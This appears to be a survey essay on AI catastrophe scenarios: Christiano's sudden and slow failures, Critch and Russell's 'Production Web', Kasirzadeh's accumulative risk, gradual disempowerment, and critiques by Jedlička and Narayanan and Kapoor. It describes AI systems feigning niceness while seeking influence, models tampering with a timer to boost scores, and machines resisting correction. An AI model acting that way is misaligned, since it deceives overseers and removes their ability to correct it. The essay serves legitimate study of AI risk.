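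In the sudden version, training produces systems that seek influence for their own purposes. They would score well, because doing a job well is a good way to gain responsibility. Choosing the systems that seem nicest would only reward the appearance of being nice. The systems would stay useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack made many of them fail at once, and by then people could no longer recover. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but with many systems across the economy instead of one machine.

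Both versions are partly about misspecified goals. Christiano presented them as the main problems if researchers fail at "intent alignment", or making a system try to do what its operator wants. In a comment on Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), Donald Hobson suggested that most easily measured goals, optimised hard enough, would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky had made the same objection to Hibbard, and the models that later tampered with a timer to improve their scores failed in the same way on a small scale. The societal part of the story is that people carry on because they would lose to others if they stopped.

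Christiano wrote that none of his concerns was novel. He called the two versions a "whimper" and a "bang", terms Bostrom had used for two of his groups in 2002, but did not mention Bostrom. The gentle tone of the slow version misled some readers. One commenter complained that an article in Vox had missed the violence in both versions. The commenter argued that by the time either occurred, any effective army would consist of robots controlled by AI systems in conflict with people.

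### Companies that nobody steers

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, described scenarios in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. He attributed this to "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue in much the same way no matter who carries out each part. His clearest examples are wars and economies. If a cautious manager refuses to automate a company, a competitor takes its customers, and automation goes ahead anyway.

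*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of dangers to whole societies, contains the most detailed of these stories, "The Production Web". Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and a version of it replaces engineers. Companies that insist on human staff can't match their competitors' prices. Most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments, goods become cheaper, and life improves in almost every country.

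Meanwhile, automated companies in construction, materials, power and freight begin to trade mainly with one another, because other automated companies respond fastest. Together, these companies and factories that can build almost anything no longer need people. The companies pursue a mix of profit, size, market share and status, goals they learned by imitating business leaders. Eventually they deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by then people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them easily.

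A simple calculation shows why people might react late. Suppose that automated companies start with 1% of the economy and grow by 20% a year while the rest grows by 5%. They reach 10% of the economy after 18 years, half after about 34 and 90% after 51. Human-run companies keep growing throughout, so no year stands out as the time to act.

Critics asked why an automated company that faithfully served its shareholders would act against their interests, when it could join the same network and be just as efficient. One answer is that damage to shared resources falls mostly on other people. For example, 1,000 companies might each be able to earn their owners $1 million by doing $5 million in damage, shared equally among the owners of all the companies. Each company's owners would bear only $5,000 of the damage it does, so a perfectly loyal manager would go ahead. If every manager did so, each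 company's owners would gain $1 million and lose $5 million.

Governments often solve such problems with laws. Critch and Russell want regulation of algorithms and point to American rules for food and drugs as a precedent. Their story therefore depends on regulators failing. In the story, regulators fail because the companies keep no records that people can easily read, and because countries can't agree when to slow down.

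Their classification is based on who created a technology and what they expected or intended. The last column of this table adds an early scenario that fits each type.

| Type of harm | What sets it apart | Early scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is accountable for the technology | Kaczynski's society that can't turn off its machines |
| Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major effect on society | Vinge's awakening that surprises the researchers |
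| Worse than expected | They expected a major effect but no substantial risk | Hibbard's machine that learns to value smiles |
| Wilful indifference | They foresaw harm and accepted it as a side effect | Hibbard's companies that give machines their own pursuit of profit |
| Criminal weaponisation | Private groups intended harm | Joy's engineered plague |
| State weaponisation | A government intended harm | Gubrud's war with nanotechnology |

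Critch and Russell concede that a classification can be complete but useless, such as one based on whether the day of the month is a prime number. Their own classification shows that one machine with a bad goal is only a small part of what can go wrong. They illustrate its first type with a real event, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. Their short history of the subject includes Wiener, Good, Hibbard and Yudkowsky, but not Joy or Hanson.

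### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) gave the two scenarios new names. A "decisive" catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as the paperclip maker's takeover. An "accumulative" catastrophe builds up through smaller disruptions until society is so fragile that a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She traced the decisive view through Wiener, Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and thought philosophers had neglected the accumulative one.

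Her illustration is set in 2040, when fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed people's trust in what they see. Hackers can get into essential services through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into wars. She thinks none of the earlier harms would have been an existential threat by itself.

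An overloaded power grid shows how this could work. Suppose ten power stations can each carry 100 units and now carry 80. If one fails, the other nine take on its load and carry about 89 each. If demand has gradually risen to 92 units a station, the same failure leaves the others with about 102 each, and they all shut down. Each small increase in demand looked harmless because nothing failed at the time.

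Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, however. Her argument explains how a collapse could be sudden, but it still needs a reason why the survivors could never rebuild.

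Kasirzadeh also hoped to settle a quarrel between two groups of researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2023 that his fears were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If harms such as surveillance and manipulation can add up to a collapse, people who work on them are also reducing existential risk. But the two kinds of danger call for different supervision. Kasirzadeh wanted central control over the development of very advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators to watch for smaller harms building up across different parts of society.

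### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They thought a less visible reason mattered more, which is that these systems need people in order to work, and nobody has seen what happens when they no longer do.

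| System | Why it needs people | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour receives about 60% of American output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it | Machines do the work, and companies produce mainly for other machines |
| Culture | Ideas spread through human minds, so those that destroy their followers tend to die out | Machines create and pass on ideas, including ones that harm people |
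| State | It needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who may refuse to cooperate | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines do the policing |

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from its citizens' work and spending. If half of them stop working and buying in protest, it loses 40% of its revenue. If 95% of its revenue comes from the profits of AI companies and only 5% from citizens, it loses 2.5% in the same protest. The citizens can still vote, but they have lost a way to punish a government that ignores how they vote.

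Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and often give them less say. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the dependence that helped create them. But even an oil state is restrained by its need for human police and soldiers, and automation could remove that restraint too.

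Each system could also weaken the others. If machines take people's jobs, the government might tax AI companies and support the unemployed. People would have an income, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their work. Moravec had relied on such taxes to protect people from robot industries. Kulveit and colleagues think taxing AI companies to support people would move the danger from the economy to the state.

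"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over the direction of the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because machines use them more profitably. Neither outcome requires a machine to disobey its owner. The paper counts both as an enormous loss, but relative disempowerment is a catastrophe only to someone who thinks people need power as well as comfort.

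The paper gives no probability of its own. It quotes a 2024 estimate by Critch, based on personal judgement rather than a model, of an additional 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. The argument nevertheless reached the academic mainstream within months, when *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presented a version of it in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

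Much of the reasoning is older, but Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Cade on rival governments, Joy on dependence or Hanson's 1994 paper on wages. They do cite Hanson's 2016 book, Christiano, Critch and Russell, and Bostrom's 2002 paper, quoting its description of a whimper. Kasirzadeh quotes the same paper for its warning about a superintelligence with a faulty goal. The idea of societal catastrophe thus returned partly through Bostrom and Hanson and partly through political scientists and economists who did not draw on the early debate.

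### Whether aligned AI would keep people in control

The main objection is that a slow danger gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts gradual disempowerment with an AI takeover or a coup, in which powerful opponents would resist and people might notice too late. Gradual disempowerment would become easier to understand as it began, and people could use powerful AI to help deal with it. The essay suggests leaving much of the work until then. It adds that refusing to hand decisions to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people would lose the benefit of its better judgement.

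Defenders of the paper ask who would give the AI its instructions. Companies and governments develop and run most AI systems, and a system aligned with an institution serves people only as well as the institution does. The state might keep the most capable systems for itself and allow citizens only weaker ones, which could not help them organise an effective protest. Even an honest, law-abiding assistant might tell a user that only a massive reform of the government would help, then decline to explain how to bring this about because the methods were illegal.

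These replies assume that institutions have already stopped answering to the public. While voters can still change the law, they can demand access to good AI advice and laws that let them act on it. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates to represent people's interests, so the two sides agree that aligned AI could help but disagree about when to prepare. If the remedy works only while people still have some power over their institutions, waiting for clear signs of trouble is risky even if it develops slowly.

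Critics also point out that people would still own companies and hold political office. Defenders answer that people can keep formal power while losing real control. The British government, for example, does many things in the king's name that he does not decide. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who observed that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their strong starting position. But many of those landowners stayed comfortable, so the example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

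Others doubt that humanity would still fail to coordinate by the time industry was boiling the oceans. Jedlička (2026) generalizes this criticism in *Why do we need social singularity*. He argues that in both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues, changes in one part of society make matters worse in another, with almost nothing to counteract them. Real societies have strikes, protest movements and politicians who gain votes by opposing unpopular changes.

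People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superhuman machines might disrupt society before any such machine exists, and calls this a "social singularity". Resistance could stop this disruption, redirect it or lead to serious conflict, which brings his argument close to de Garis's. He does not estimate which outcome is most likely.

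Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and revolution. They argue that automated surveillance and policing could stop unrest before it became effective. That answer works only late in the process. His objection is strongest in the early years, when human police would have to enforce an unpopular change on their own neighbours.

### One machine, many machines or neither

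The picture of a single runaway system persisted. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They expected an inner alignment failure, in which a machine ends up with goals other than those its training rewarded. Similarly, evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but people now enjoy artificial sweeteners that provide almost no energy.

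The sweetener example shows that training can produce a preference the trainer did not want. Unlike evolution, though, developers can inspect and correct the result to some extent. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that correction will fail once a machine is powerful enough to resist it, so developers must succeed before then. They propose a worldwide halt under an international treaty, which moves them towards Joy and Gubrud and away from the young Yudkowsky, who wanted to evade regulation.

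Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted both scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like More in 1998, they expected change to take decades because companies must first reorganise, as factories did for electric motors. They also expected people to stay in charge, with more and more human work consisting of supervising AI. They argued that a business would not give great power to a machine that had never shown it could interpret ordinary instructions sensibly, so a paperclip maker would fail long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

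Narayanan and Kapoor's account is a good answer to the scenario of a takeover within weeks, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument does not depend on a sudden advance or on machines carrying out instructions incorrectly. A business that tests its AI carefully and finds it reliable has more reason to let it work unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor take unemployment, inequality and the concentration of power seriously, but they treat them as problems that policy can manage.

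One can also accept both pictures. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the 2025 paper, warns that failing to align superintelligence could cause a faster and more dramatic disaster, and that gradual disempowerment would still threaten a world that avoided it. If, for illustration, the chance of a sudden disaster is 20% and gradual disempowerment would follow in 30% of the worlds that avoid it, the combined risk is 44%. Perfectly aligning individual systems would reduce it only to 30%, unless aligned machines also made gradual disempowerment easier to prevent.

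Surveys of AI risk now commonly include both misspecified goals and societal upheaval. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a separate category for gradual loss of control, which many agents cause together without anyone intending it. In its main example, machines displace workers until people can't afford what they need to survive. Much of the remedy would therefore have to come after the technology is in use, through managing its spread and meeting people's needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, similarly discusses loss of control as a malfunction of AI systems and places unemployment and threats to human autonomy under "systemic risks".
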